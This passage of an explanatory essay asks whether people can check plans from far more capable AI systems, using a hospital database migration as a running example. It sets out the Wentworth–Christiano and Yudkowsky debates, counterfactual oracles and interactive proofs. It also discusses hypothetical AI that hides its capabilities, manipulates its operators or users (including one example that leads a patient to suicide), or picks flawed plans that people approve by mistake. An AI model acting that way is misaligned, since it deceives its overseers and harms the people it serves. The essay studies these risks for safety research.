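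How much danger can be put into a formula. Let δ be the largest difference, for any event, between the probability that the model gives it and its true probability if the hospital carries out the plan. Then the true risk satisfies

P(harm | π) ≤ ε + δ.

A proof inside the model can establish ε but not δ. If the verifier proves that the risk is below one in 10,000, but the model omits a program with a 3 per cent chance of corrupting somebody's allergy entry, the true risk may be about 3 per cent, and reducing ε further would barely lower it.

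A modeller can reduce this problem by assuming that any outside program could read the old database at any time, rather than listing the programs that do. The proof would then have to cover all of them. But a very cautious model may leave no plan that the verifier can prove safe. The hospital would also have to define harm precisely, including, for example, whether a doctor's four-minute wait for an allergy record counts, and whether the answer is the same in the emergency department as in a routine clinic.

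This approach still has one large advantage over questioning the planner about each plan. The head of records has only until Friday to question the planner, whereas experts can spend years examining and testing a world model before anyone relies on it, and can then use it to check thousands of plans.

### Mathematical proofs that nobody has followed

In mathematics, people have now received results that they could not have found themselves and did not see the system find. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. The company also released proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved, and Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in the released proofs.

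A successful Lean check confirms that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. Readers can rely on that result without knowing how the AI found the proof, or even understanding the proof. They still have to read the statement and its definitions, because Lean can't check whether these express what mathematicians meant. Reading them is usually far less work than reading the proof.

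On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

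OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after it released them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another fourteen, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. A faithful Lean translation of the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign, but without one, somebody had to find the error by reading.

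That kind of reading is slow even for experts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof. Buzzard's count also shows that a correct result may be worth little to a specialist, which a Lean check does not measure.

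A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that people read, in which case it doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that they did not match. In one lemma, the written proof claims more than the Lean code establishes.

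The theorem may well be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

The head of records could run into the same problem. A validator might approve the formal version of the weekend plan while she reads the planner's English description of it. If the description leaves out a step or overstates what the formal plan guarantees, the validator's approval does not cover what she thinks she has approved. The planner's answers to her questions would also be in English, so someone would have to compare them with the formal plan too.

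Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. The Navier–Stokes problem had an agreed statement long before any AI worked on it, so readers knew what the formal version should mean. No such statement exists for "the patients will be safe this weekend", so the user has to write one.

### Halting programs, fraud and insecure code

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the theory of NP supports much less than people think. NP is defined as a class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Since these problems are selected for easy checking, even if checking is easier than finding for them, it doesn't follow that the same is true of plans in general.

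He gives an example in which checking a program is harder than writing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, since it can just print one word and end. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The example compares two different tasks. For a fixed question, such as whether a particular program halts, checking the answer can't be harder than finding it, because a checker can always ignore the evidence and work out the answer. The difficulty arises when someone has to judge whatever program another party gives them. A user with a planner is in that position, so the example is relevant to her even though it doesn't contradict the theory.

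Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that most people's confidence in checking comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they can write it.

He treated the halting example as a problem of borderline cases. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile delivered is barely over six inches, its height is hard to verify, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who orders a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

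The head of records could follow this advice and reject any plan whose safety she cannot see. That would protect her from many bad plans, but the strange sequence of batches may be the only one that fits into a weekend. If she insists on a plan that her staff can follow, she may have to go back to running both databases for several weeks, and the hospital would gain nothing from the planner's greater ability.

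Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful plans doesn't help with bad plans that look fine. An adversary searching for something that will pass the check will look for flaws that fool both the checking method and the person using it. A check against an adversary therefore has to work for every possible input. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss some errors. If the penalty for missing one were death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Catching fraud is easy only if nobody expects investigators to catch all of it, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

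Christiano pointed out that if errors carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to an AI. He agreed that it is very hard to establish that software has no security flaws, and said this is because an attacker can put all their effort into one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. But confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone has found it, and people could have other AI systems look for flaws.

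If one of a plan's 1,000 steps is flawed and a reviewer has time to examine 50 closely, a random selection will include the flawed step one time in twenty. A reviewer who knows which step to look at needs to examine only that step.

Christiano asked for a counterexample: insecure code whose flaw is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He mentioned juries, which he considers very unreliable even though each lawyer can point out the flaws in the other's case. Christiano thought the question was easier to test than Wentworth suggested. Researchers could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries from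 a competition for code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Christiano then left the discussion and offered Wentworth the last word.

Neither argument settles the hospital's case. Christiano's argument depends on someone finding the flaw and pointing it out, but a user questioning a single planner may have nobody to do this. It also works best where a demonstration is harmless. A programmer can attack a copy of the software, but a rehearsal at the hospital leaves out the real patients and most of the outside systems. A meaningful chance of catching a bad plan is enough only if the hospital can recover from those that get through.

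Wentworth's argument shows that no check works against everything an adversary might submit. It does not show that a typical plan resembles an arbitrary computer program, or that a planner could not write easily checked plans if users demanded them. His reply about missing counterexamples shows that hidden flaws could be common, but gives little reason to believe that they are. Of the two claims, Christiano's is the one that experiments can test, because researchers can plant flaws in plans and measure how long people take to confirm those flaws.

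### Flaws that a user would not look for

Wentworth restated the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He guessed that most of the difference between their views on AI came from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. As evidence against it, he expected that researching a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would reveal a flaw that he had not noticed but that clearly made his life worse. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expected similar unnoticed flaws when people delegate AI safety work to AI systems, because people don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to.

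Several people replied that he had changed the subject. The disputed claim was that checking is *easier* than producing, and his examples show only that checking isn't always easy. A person who can't build a chair can still tell whether one holds their weight. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would matter here only if noticing them were harder than building a better refrigerator from scratch. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't help the head of records much. She already knows she couldn't have found the plan herself. She needs to know whether her check is good enough, and a check can be much easier than planning and still miss the flaw that harms a patient.

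Wentworth clarified that he meant problems such as a sore neck from a badly placed screen. People adjust to the awkward angle without noticing, and the pain comes hours later, with no obvious cause. He said his argument needs only one important property that people can't verify, as long as their survival depends on it. In the hospital example, this would be a plan that passes every test on timing, backups and record counts but fails on one drug code that nobody thought to test.

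In another exchange below the essay, one participant imagined an AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one according to the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer may be able to check the logic, but doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. A reply objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all, let alone a hard one, until somebody writes down how to score refrigerators. Complexity theory is therefore of little use here. People can't use the theory of NP to show that ordinary plans are easy to check, or the halting problem to show that they are hard to check.

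Some participants suspected that Wentworth and Christiano were both right, but about different kinds of work. Mathematical proofs are easier to validate than air conditioners, which the two men had also argued about. One reply added that time matters as well as difficulty, since engineers sometimes discovered that a promising technology was a bad idea only after they had built and sold it, in some cases decades later. A hospital can face a shorter delay of the same kind, as the VA did with the drug identifiers that were wrong for more than two years. Even the most careful check on Friday would miss a fault that appears only when older records are used with new prescriptions. Because of such faults, the head of records has to ask how long the hospital can keep the old database working after the move.

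## The view that people cannot check the plans of a far more capable system

So far, the head of records has tested only things her staff understand, such as disk space, drug codes and hours. Yudkowsky doubts that a user could test enough if the planner were far more capable than the user. He has given several reasons, of varying strength. An explanation may be too long to read, or may rest on facts that nobody can test. A plan may work through parts of the world that the user does not understand. A planner that picks plans because people approve them will sometimes pick one that people approve by mistake.

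### Explanations too long to read

Karnofsky's program ended by reporting the best action it had found. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that Karnofsky had named this step without explaining how it would work. He made the same objection to three other steps: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, and choosing an action when there are too many to try.

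He illustrated the last of these with Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but finding the shortest solution is much harder. By his account, people needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for hard problems will therefore return a good plan that its method happened to reach, but rarely the best one, so the user's goal only partly determines the plan. If the head of records asks for speed and the plan also renumbers every ward, the renumbering may be a by-product of the search method, and she cannot infer from her goal that it is harmless.

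Asking a far more capable system why it chose a plan may not help people check it. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Each ends in a position that the program has rated with a formula tuned on a huge number of games. Reading one billion continuations at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would still have to trust the ratings.

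A proof that a move wins can be much smaller than the search that found it, because it needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's replies. If both sides always have 30 options, four rounds of play allow 30⁸, or about 656 billion, continuations, but the proof needs only 30⁴, or 810,000, of them. That is still too many to read, but the user can pick the reply she fears most and ask how the program would answer it. Her question can expose a mistake, though it tests only that reply.

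In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no such shortcut, a planner claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. When someone asks why, the answer depends on how the protein folds, which people in 2012 could not confirm by reasoning.

However, they could have tested the claim, at some expense, by making the protein and measuring its shape. The tools have also improved. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin*, published on the website of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), says that critics became quieter about protein folding after AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. How much a user must take on faith therefore depends on her tools as well as her intelligence. But even if the protein has the right shape, only a trial on patients could show that it cures anyone.

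The hospital has the same difficulty if the planner predicts that the pharmacy software will handle Sunday's load and nobody has a copy of the software to test. A longer explanation from the planner will not help the hospital check that prediction.

### Effects that reading the plan does not reveal

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from AI systems that are smarter than people. Point 28 is that such a system considers options people would not think of, so people cannot check all the possibilities it examines. Point 29 is that the consequences of its outputs depend on how the real world works, which nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

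Point 36 gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. Yudkowsky applies this to the human mind, which people also understand poorly. He expects a far more capable system to find ways of influencing its operators that would work even if they saw the strategy, since they would not understand why it worked.

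Suppose one step of the hospital's weekend plan restarts the laboratory's server twice at 4.10 on Sunday morning. The step works because of a fault in the server that no technician knows about. The head of records can read the step, and a technician can confirm it is possible, but neither can tell from the text that the second restart also empties a list of blood results waiting for collection.

People can learn regularities that they don't yet know. Given a finished air conditioner, the thirteenth-century reader could feel the cold air at the vent. A teacher could show separately that a gas warms when compressed and cools as it expands, and the reader could repeat both demonstrations. Similarly, the planner could name the fault in the server, and a technician could reproduce it on a spare machine. Questions help here because they can turn an unfamiliar step into a claim that people can test.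 But a reader who has learned why the air is cold still won't know what happens if the refrigerant leaks, unless the teacher mentions leaks or the reader thinks to ask.

### What Yudkowsky denies, and what he leaves open

Yudkowsky's firmest claim about checking, in point 30, covers only very powerful plans. He calls an action pivotal if it prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He does not advocate this, and uses it only to show how much power a pivotal action would need. People cannot carry out such an action today, so he argues that a plan for one would have to rely on things that the planner has worked out and people do not know. In his view, people therefore could not trace all of the plan's results from their own knowledge.

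His conclusion is that no output of an AGI is both pivotal and checkable by people in a way that would make it safe to use. In symbols,

there is no x such that pivotal(x) and checkable(x).

This view allows for any number of checkable plans that are useful but not pivotal, such as moving a hospital's records or designing a bridge.

Yudkowsky came close to making an exception in a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem were somehow enough to save the world, trying to build a system that could find it would be a plausible approach, though not a certain one. His reason was that a system might find the proof without thinking very deeply about mathematics. He did not think the same was true of a system that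 helps to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

Points 28 and 29 are broader and do affect lesser plans, though how much they matter depends on what the user needs to know. Yudkowsky says that if a person can fully understand all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI is much weaker than people in that field. The head of records can ignore some effects, such as the weekend's electricity bill, but she needs to know which ones are safe to ignore. This is harder to judge when the planner finds unusual routes.

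In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called the claim that people could not check such plans probably wrong and clearly overconfident. As in his exchange with Wentworth, he appealed to practical experience, this time in research and development. He said he mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. Wentworth's objection about adversaries applies to this disagreement too.

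His objection to pivotal acts may be more important. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as helping with alignment research or showing convincingly that a system is unsafe. If so, people could refuse every plan they cannot check and still make progress, and point 30 would matter much less.

Christiano also doubts that capable systems will necessarily know much that people don't. Such systems might understand roughly the same things as people but have other advantages, such as speed and low cost. The hospital's planner fits this description, apart from the imagined server restart, because its advantage is speed and its schedule consists of steps a technician knows.

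In the comments below his essay, Christiano withdrew one part of this argument, the claim that AI systems would make human work on alignment obsolete while they were still worse than people in many ways. The essay also lists difficulties that support Yudkowsky. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering, even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. Other bad actions might have no recognisable consequences for many years. Both men therefore agree that people may be unable to check a plan, but they disagree about whether people will have to rely on such plans. Neither essay offers measurements that could settle this.

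### Plans that stay small or can be undone

If users cannot check a system's powerful plans, they can ask it for weaker ones. In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed systems, Yudkowsky describes a planner that avoids unnecessary effects and tells its user about any large effects it still expects, so the user can check them. He thinks this is probably much easier to build than a system that correctly predicts everything people would count as harm, but he warns that a naive version could reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact.

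The hospital could move one ward first and keep the old database ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden fault spoils one prescription in 1,000. After the first bad prescription, staff need three days to trace it and switch back. If r is the share of prescriptions that the fault spoils, N the number written per day and D the delay in days, the expected number of further bad prescriptions is

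r × N × D.

That makes 12 more bad prescriptions across the hospital, at 4,000 prescriptions a day, or 0.3 on a single ward, at 100 a day. The trial reduces the number of prescriptions a day (N) but not the time before someone notices the fault (D). If the fault went unnoticed for two years, even the ward would have about 73 more bad prescriptions. A small plan therefore offers good protection only if its faults show quickly and the hospital can still reverse the plan then. A slow plan can also help, as long as the warning signs come before the harm.

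*AGI Ruin* raises two objections to small plans. Point 5 is that using only weak, harmless systems does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, which matters for the fate of the world but which the hospital can ignore. The hospital has more reason to worry about point 31, which is that a system aware of its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, including about how capable it is. If that is right, a hundred harmless small plans are good evidence of the planner's skill but weaker evidence of what it would do with a large plan.

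Christiano answers that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and that this would weed out any system that hid its abilities. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous. These are reasons to expect fewer deceptive planners, but they do not help a user interpret a particular answer. Point 31 covers only facts about the AI that it might hide, so the head of records can still measure the disks.

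### Plans chosen because users approve them

Yudkowsky predicted in 2012 that people would soon tire of taking the planner's answers on faith and would tell it to produce only plans they could understand. He thought this would cause other problems, because the planner would then be choosing plans partly for their effect on the user.

Suppose that each plan has a true value, V, which the user would give it if she knew all its consequences, and an apparent value, A, which she gives it after asking her questions. The difference is her error, e, so that

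A = V + e.

In this invented example, higher numbers are better and a negative number means serious harm.

| Candidate plan | True value | User's error | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both databases for several weeks | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Move in one weekend with no way back | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| Move in one weekend with a tested way back | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Move in one weekend with one drug code mistranslated | −50 | +59 | 9 |

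If the planner considers only the first three plans, the one with the highest apparent value is also the best. If it also considers the fourth, choosing by apparent value gives the worst plan. The planner can cause this just by proposing whatever the user would rate most highly, without intending any harm or even knowing about the drug code.

A larger search makes this worse. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is harmful but looks better than any sound plan. A planner that compares n independent candidates and proposes the best-looking one will propose a harmful plan with probability

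1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is 1 per cent for 10 candidates, 63 per cent for 1,000, and more than 99.99 per cent for 10,000. If good questions made such plans ten times rarer, a planner would cancel the improvement by comparing ten times as many candidates.

The calculation applies only if the planner ranks plans by how they look to the user. If it ranks them by how good it estimates they are and then asks for her approval, her judgement can only remove plans, and the worst her mistakes can do is leave a bad plan in. The planner's errors could still favour bad plans in the same way, but they would be errors about the plans' value, not about what pleases her.

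Developers may produce the first kind of planner without meaning to. Point 20 of *AGI Ruin* is that people who rate an AI's outputs make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. Christiano lists the same difficulty. He also agrees that developers probably can't build any reward that people should want an arbitrarily capable system to maximize. He is most optimistic about training in which the process that assigns the reward becomes more capable along with the system.

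Explanations have the same problem as plans. Yudkowsky considered a planner that picks the explanation x that best matches the user's beliefs to reality. If B(x) is what she believes after hearing x, and W(x) is what then happens, the planner looks for the x with the highest value of

match(B(x), W(x)).

The system can raise this score by correcting her beliefs or by changing events to match them. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, believing this, commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate.

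Scoring something else creates different problems. If the planner is scored only on the outcome, it may tell the user something false because that leads her to a good result. If it is scored on her happiness, it has a reason to persuade her to take drugs. Arbital therefore lists as an open problem how to have a system explain things to its programmers without making the programmers part of what it optimises.

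The general argument is that a system whose goal involves other people has a reason to influence them. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, gives the example of a system that follows instructions and predicts that it will do better if the instructions are easier. Arbital's *User maximization* traces the mistake to the formula the system maximises. The system can succeed only by carrying out the instructions if they are a fixed input, but if they are a variable inside the formula, it can also succeed by getting the user to change them. The hospital's planner might persuade the head of records that only current patients' files need to move by Monday. The revised plan would then meet its goal, and the planner could answer every question about it truthfully.

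These arguments show that a system would have a reason to manipulate people, but not how well it could do so. Yudkowsky expects that a system capable of pivotal acts could also manipulate people very well. Christiano thinks a system could as easily become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulation, especially if its developers train it mainly for research.

### Systems that predict what the user would say

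In the discussion below Arbital's entry, Christiano defended systems that predict their users' wishes. He started with a planner that is safe as long as it consults a person, then changed it to consult her only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of her answer. He claimed that the changed planner would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or the original was unsafe too. In a stronger version of the claim, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. For example, he did not expect a planner to predict, outside exceptional circumstances, that he would give an instruction that led to his own death.

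Yudkowsky answered that a correct prediction can still lead to disaster. The planner's search might find an extreme proposal that would kill the user but that she would approve by mistake, and the planner would correctly predict her approval. This is the case in the fourth row of the table, with a predicted rating in place of a real one.

Christiano thought a program could learn to recognise most instructions that people would strongly object to. But he accepted that something might go wrong if the planner optimised its plans to get past that program, and he had already said the planner should never do this. Both men therefore think it is dangerous to search for plans that will be approved, but they disagree about whether a design like Christiano's would avoid such a search.

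Yudkowsky (2015) added in a comment that individually reasonable predictions can combine into a serious error. He imagined a user who checks a plan from ten angles. Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the flaw from each. She will probably miss it on any given check, so a planner that always acts on its best guess will predict ten misses. But if the checks are independent, the chance that she misses the flaw in all ten is only 0.6 per cent. A planner that drew each predicted answer at random with the right probability would avoid this particular error.

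Yudkowsky's other example is harder to repair. The user can see into ten barrels, but the planner can't. She has called the contents of the first nine red, so the planner predicts red for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given her earlier answers, but to her it is obviously wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that predictions have to be accurate, not just reasonable given past data. The example also gives a reason to keep asking the real head of records, since a list of her earlier approvals won't contain her objection to something new.

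### An oracle that gains nothing by persuading

One way to avoid selecting for approval is to make sure that the system gets no reward for what its answers do to people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed such a system. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume the worst, that the oracle wants people to release it and that at least one possible answer would make them do so. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

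1. The user asks about a measurable quantity, F, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, an event E called an erasure hides the answer.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

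The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by giving the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)².

Suppose the oracle is asked how many allergy entries will be unreadable at noon on Sunday, and it predicts 30 with certainty. If an erasure happens, the answer "30" scores 0 and the reassuring answer "none" scores −900. With one erasure in every 100 questions, answering "none" lowers the oracle's score by 9 points on average. The oracle gains nothing from the reassuring answer, because it has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time the head of records reads it.

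But to score the answer after an erasure, the hospital has to carry out the move without having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about a medical treatment, where asking whether it will work is useful only if people actually test it whenever an erasure happens. The head of records would be committing to an unexamined plan in a small share of cases. She could ask about a rehearsal on copied data instead, but the answer would cover only the rehearsal.

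The answer also describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When people saw it, each profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions, but not for those people read. For the most profitable company, a perfect oracle would predict 25, but the actual profit would be 32.5 if people read the prediction.

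The design also makes conversation harder. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, admits that users can no longer ask whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms. Yudkowsky's definition of the problem relies on such a series of follow-up questions. The head of records could ask several prepared questions at once, for a combined reward, or start a new oracle after the last one had shut down. But after an erasure she must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might have expected her to, and its answer would then describe a world in which she read the second oracle's answer.

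The oracle must also care only about the reward for the current question. In *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the design, one participant imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative message every time, knowing that somebody will eventually read it. The reply was that the design assumes an oracle that cares about nothing after its own episode. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought this might be hard to ensure. The method may not need a reward, however. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded after a question from Christiano that a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence could use the same method.

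Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. Further questions are risky here too, because safe answers can be combined. If five bits is the longest message that people trust, two oracles could each supply half of a ten-bit answer that might be dangerous even though each half is harmless. A user who asks one planner many short questions takes the same risk if the planner chooses its answers for their combined effect.

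## The view that questioning works when its rules expose false answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried to remove an oracle's reason to mislead people. Researchers who study interactive proofs instead assume that the party answering the questions will say whatever helps its case, and they choose questions that will probably expose a false claim.

In an interactive proof, a powerful and untrusted *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* questions it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, require that the verifier accept a valid claim and that she reject an invalid one with high probability, however cleverly the prover answers.

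### A test with a secret coin

In this field, a graph is a set of dots joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the dots of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots, six lines and two lines at every dot, but no renaming turns one into the other, because the ring is in one piece. This is easy to see in a drawing of six dots. But 100 dots can be renamed in about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every pair of graphs with different structures.

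In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a prover to show that two graphs differ:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the prover only the result.
3. The prover answers which graph she started from.
4. She compares the answer with her coin.

If the graphs differ in structure, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. It then passes one round with probability 1/2 and all 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

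The method works only because the prover doesn't know the result of the coin toss. A prover that could see the coin would pass every round with a false claim. If the prover could predict all the verifier's questions, it could write out the whole conversation in advance. That text would be a certificate, so questioning wouldn't let the verifier check anything beyond NP.

The head of records' repeated questions stopped reducing the risk at about 5 per cent, because a planner that conceals a flaw can give the same reassuring answer every time. In the graph test, repetition keeps reducing the risk because a prover with a false claim has no answer that reliably passes. If one claim in ten is false, 20 correct answers reduce the chance that the claim being tested is false to about one in 9.4 million.

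The hospital could use the same method to test a narrow claim. Suppose the planner claims that it can recognise a drug record damaged in copying. A technician tosses a coin to decide whether to damage a record, then asks the planner whether the record is damaged. Twenty correct answers would be strong evidence that the planner can recognise the kind of damage the technician makes, but would not show that it will report such damage on Sunday.

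### Thirty questions about a billion cases

Interactive proofs can confirm far more than differences between graphs. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast verifier can check a "yes" by questioning a prover of unlimited power. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that

IP = PSPACE.

A verifier with little time can therefore check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

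A method that Shamir built on shows how this is possible. In an earlier example, the hospital was unsure about 30 facts, which gave more than a billion possible starting states. Let f(x₁, …, x₃₀) be 1 if the plan fails from a given state and 0 if it does not, where each x is 1 if the corresponding fact is true and 0 if it is false. The planner claims that the plan never fails, which means that f sums to zero over all 2³⁰ states. If the hospital has an explicit model, someone can write f as a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication. Both parties keep the numbers short by working with remainders after division by a large prime.

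1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(t), which should be the total of f when t replaces x₁ and the other 29 facts take all their possible values.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0, the claimed total.
3. She then picks a random number r₁ and puts it in place of x₁. The prover now has to show that the remaining total is g₁(r₁).
4. They do the same for x₂, x₃ and so on. After 30 rounds nothing is left to add up, and the verifier works out f(r₁, …, r₃₀) herself.

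If the plan fails from even one state, the prover has to send a false g₁ to pass the check in step 2. If f has degree at most 10 in each variable, the false g₁ and the true one have the same value at no more than 10 points, so a random r₁ almost always leaves the prover with another false total to defend. In the last round, the verifier detects the false total through its own calculation. With a prime above 300 billion, a false claim passes all 30 rounds with probability below one in a billion.

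This would confirm that no failing case is missing, a kind of claim the head of records has so far had to take on trust. But she would need an exact formula for failure. The verifier's random numbers also create questions that only a formula can answer. In one, the fact "an outside clinic still uses the old database" might have the value 41,203 instead of 1 or 0. A doctor can judge whether a real situation is dangerous, but not a situation with that value. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person whose judgement nobody can write down as a formula.

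### Proof without explanation

Some interactive proofs confirm a claim while revealing nothing about how the prover found it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these *zero-knowledge proofs* in 1985.

Suppose the prover knows a renaming that turns one large graph into another and wants to keep it secret. In each round, the prover shows the verifier a freshly shuffled copy of one of the graphs. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and asks how to get the copy from it. The prover can always answer if the two graphs have the same structure. Otherwise, the copy matches at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time.

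The verifier learns nothing about the secret renaming, because she could have produced the same record alone by tossing the coin first and then shuffling the corresponding graph. The formal definition uses this idea by requiring that a fast program with no access to the prover be able to produce conversations that nobody can tell from real ones.

Under standard assumptions about encryption, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. The planner could prove that some order of the 30 batches takes less than 56 hours without revealing where any batch goes. So a person can know that a claim is true without knowing how anyone found it. The head of records would still want to see the order, because she has questions about more than how long it takes.

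These proofs also assume that the verifier makes no mistakes, though some mistakes do little harm if she lowers the pass mark. If the verifier in the first graph test misreads her coin in 5 per cent of rounds, a prover with a true claim gets through all 20 rounds only 36 per cent of the time. If she instead requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20, a true claim passes 99.7 per cent of the time and a false one 0.6 per cent.

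A predictable mistake is worse. Suppose she never renames dot 1, which has three lines in one graph and four in the other. The prover can then tell from every copy how her coin landed, and can pass every round with a false claim.

### When the claim depends on human judgement

Chen and colleagues asked how much a single prover can show when the claim depends on a black box. They cite a 2025 proof that no single-prover method works for every such computation. If changing any one of the black box's answers would change the result, the verifier would have to check them all.

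Chen and colleagues therefore consider claims that tolerate some errors. Suppose the planner has made 10,000 judgements about whether an old drug code means the same as a new one, and its conclusion would hold even if 2 per cent of them were wrong. In one version of the method, the planner first sends a short digital fingerprint of the whole list, then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the conclusion. The verifier waits until then to choose 100 entries at random, which she judges herself. If more than 2 per cent of the list is wrong, the chance that her sample contains no wrong entries is at most 13 per cent. If she checks 500 entries, the chance falls to at most about one in 24,000.

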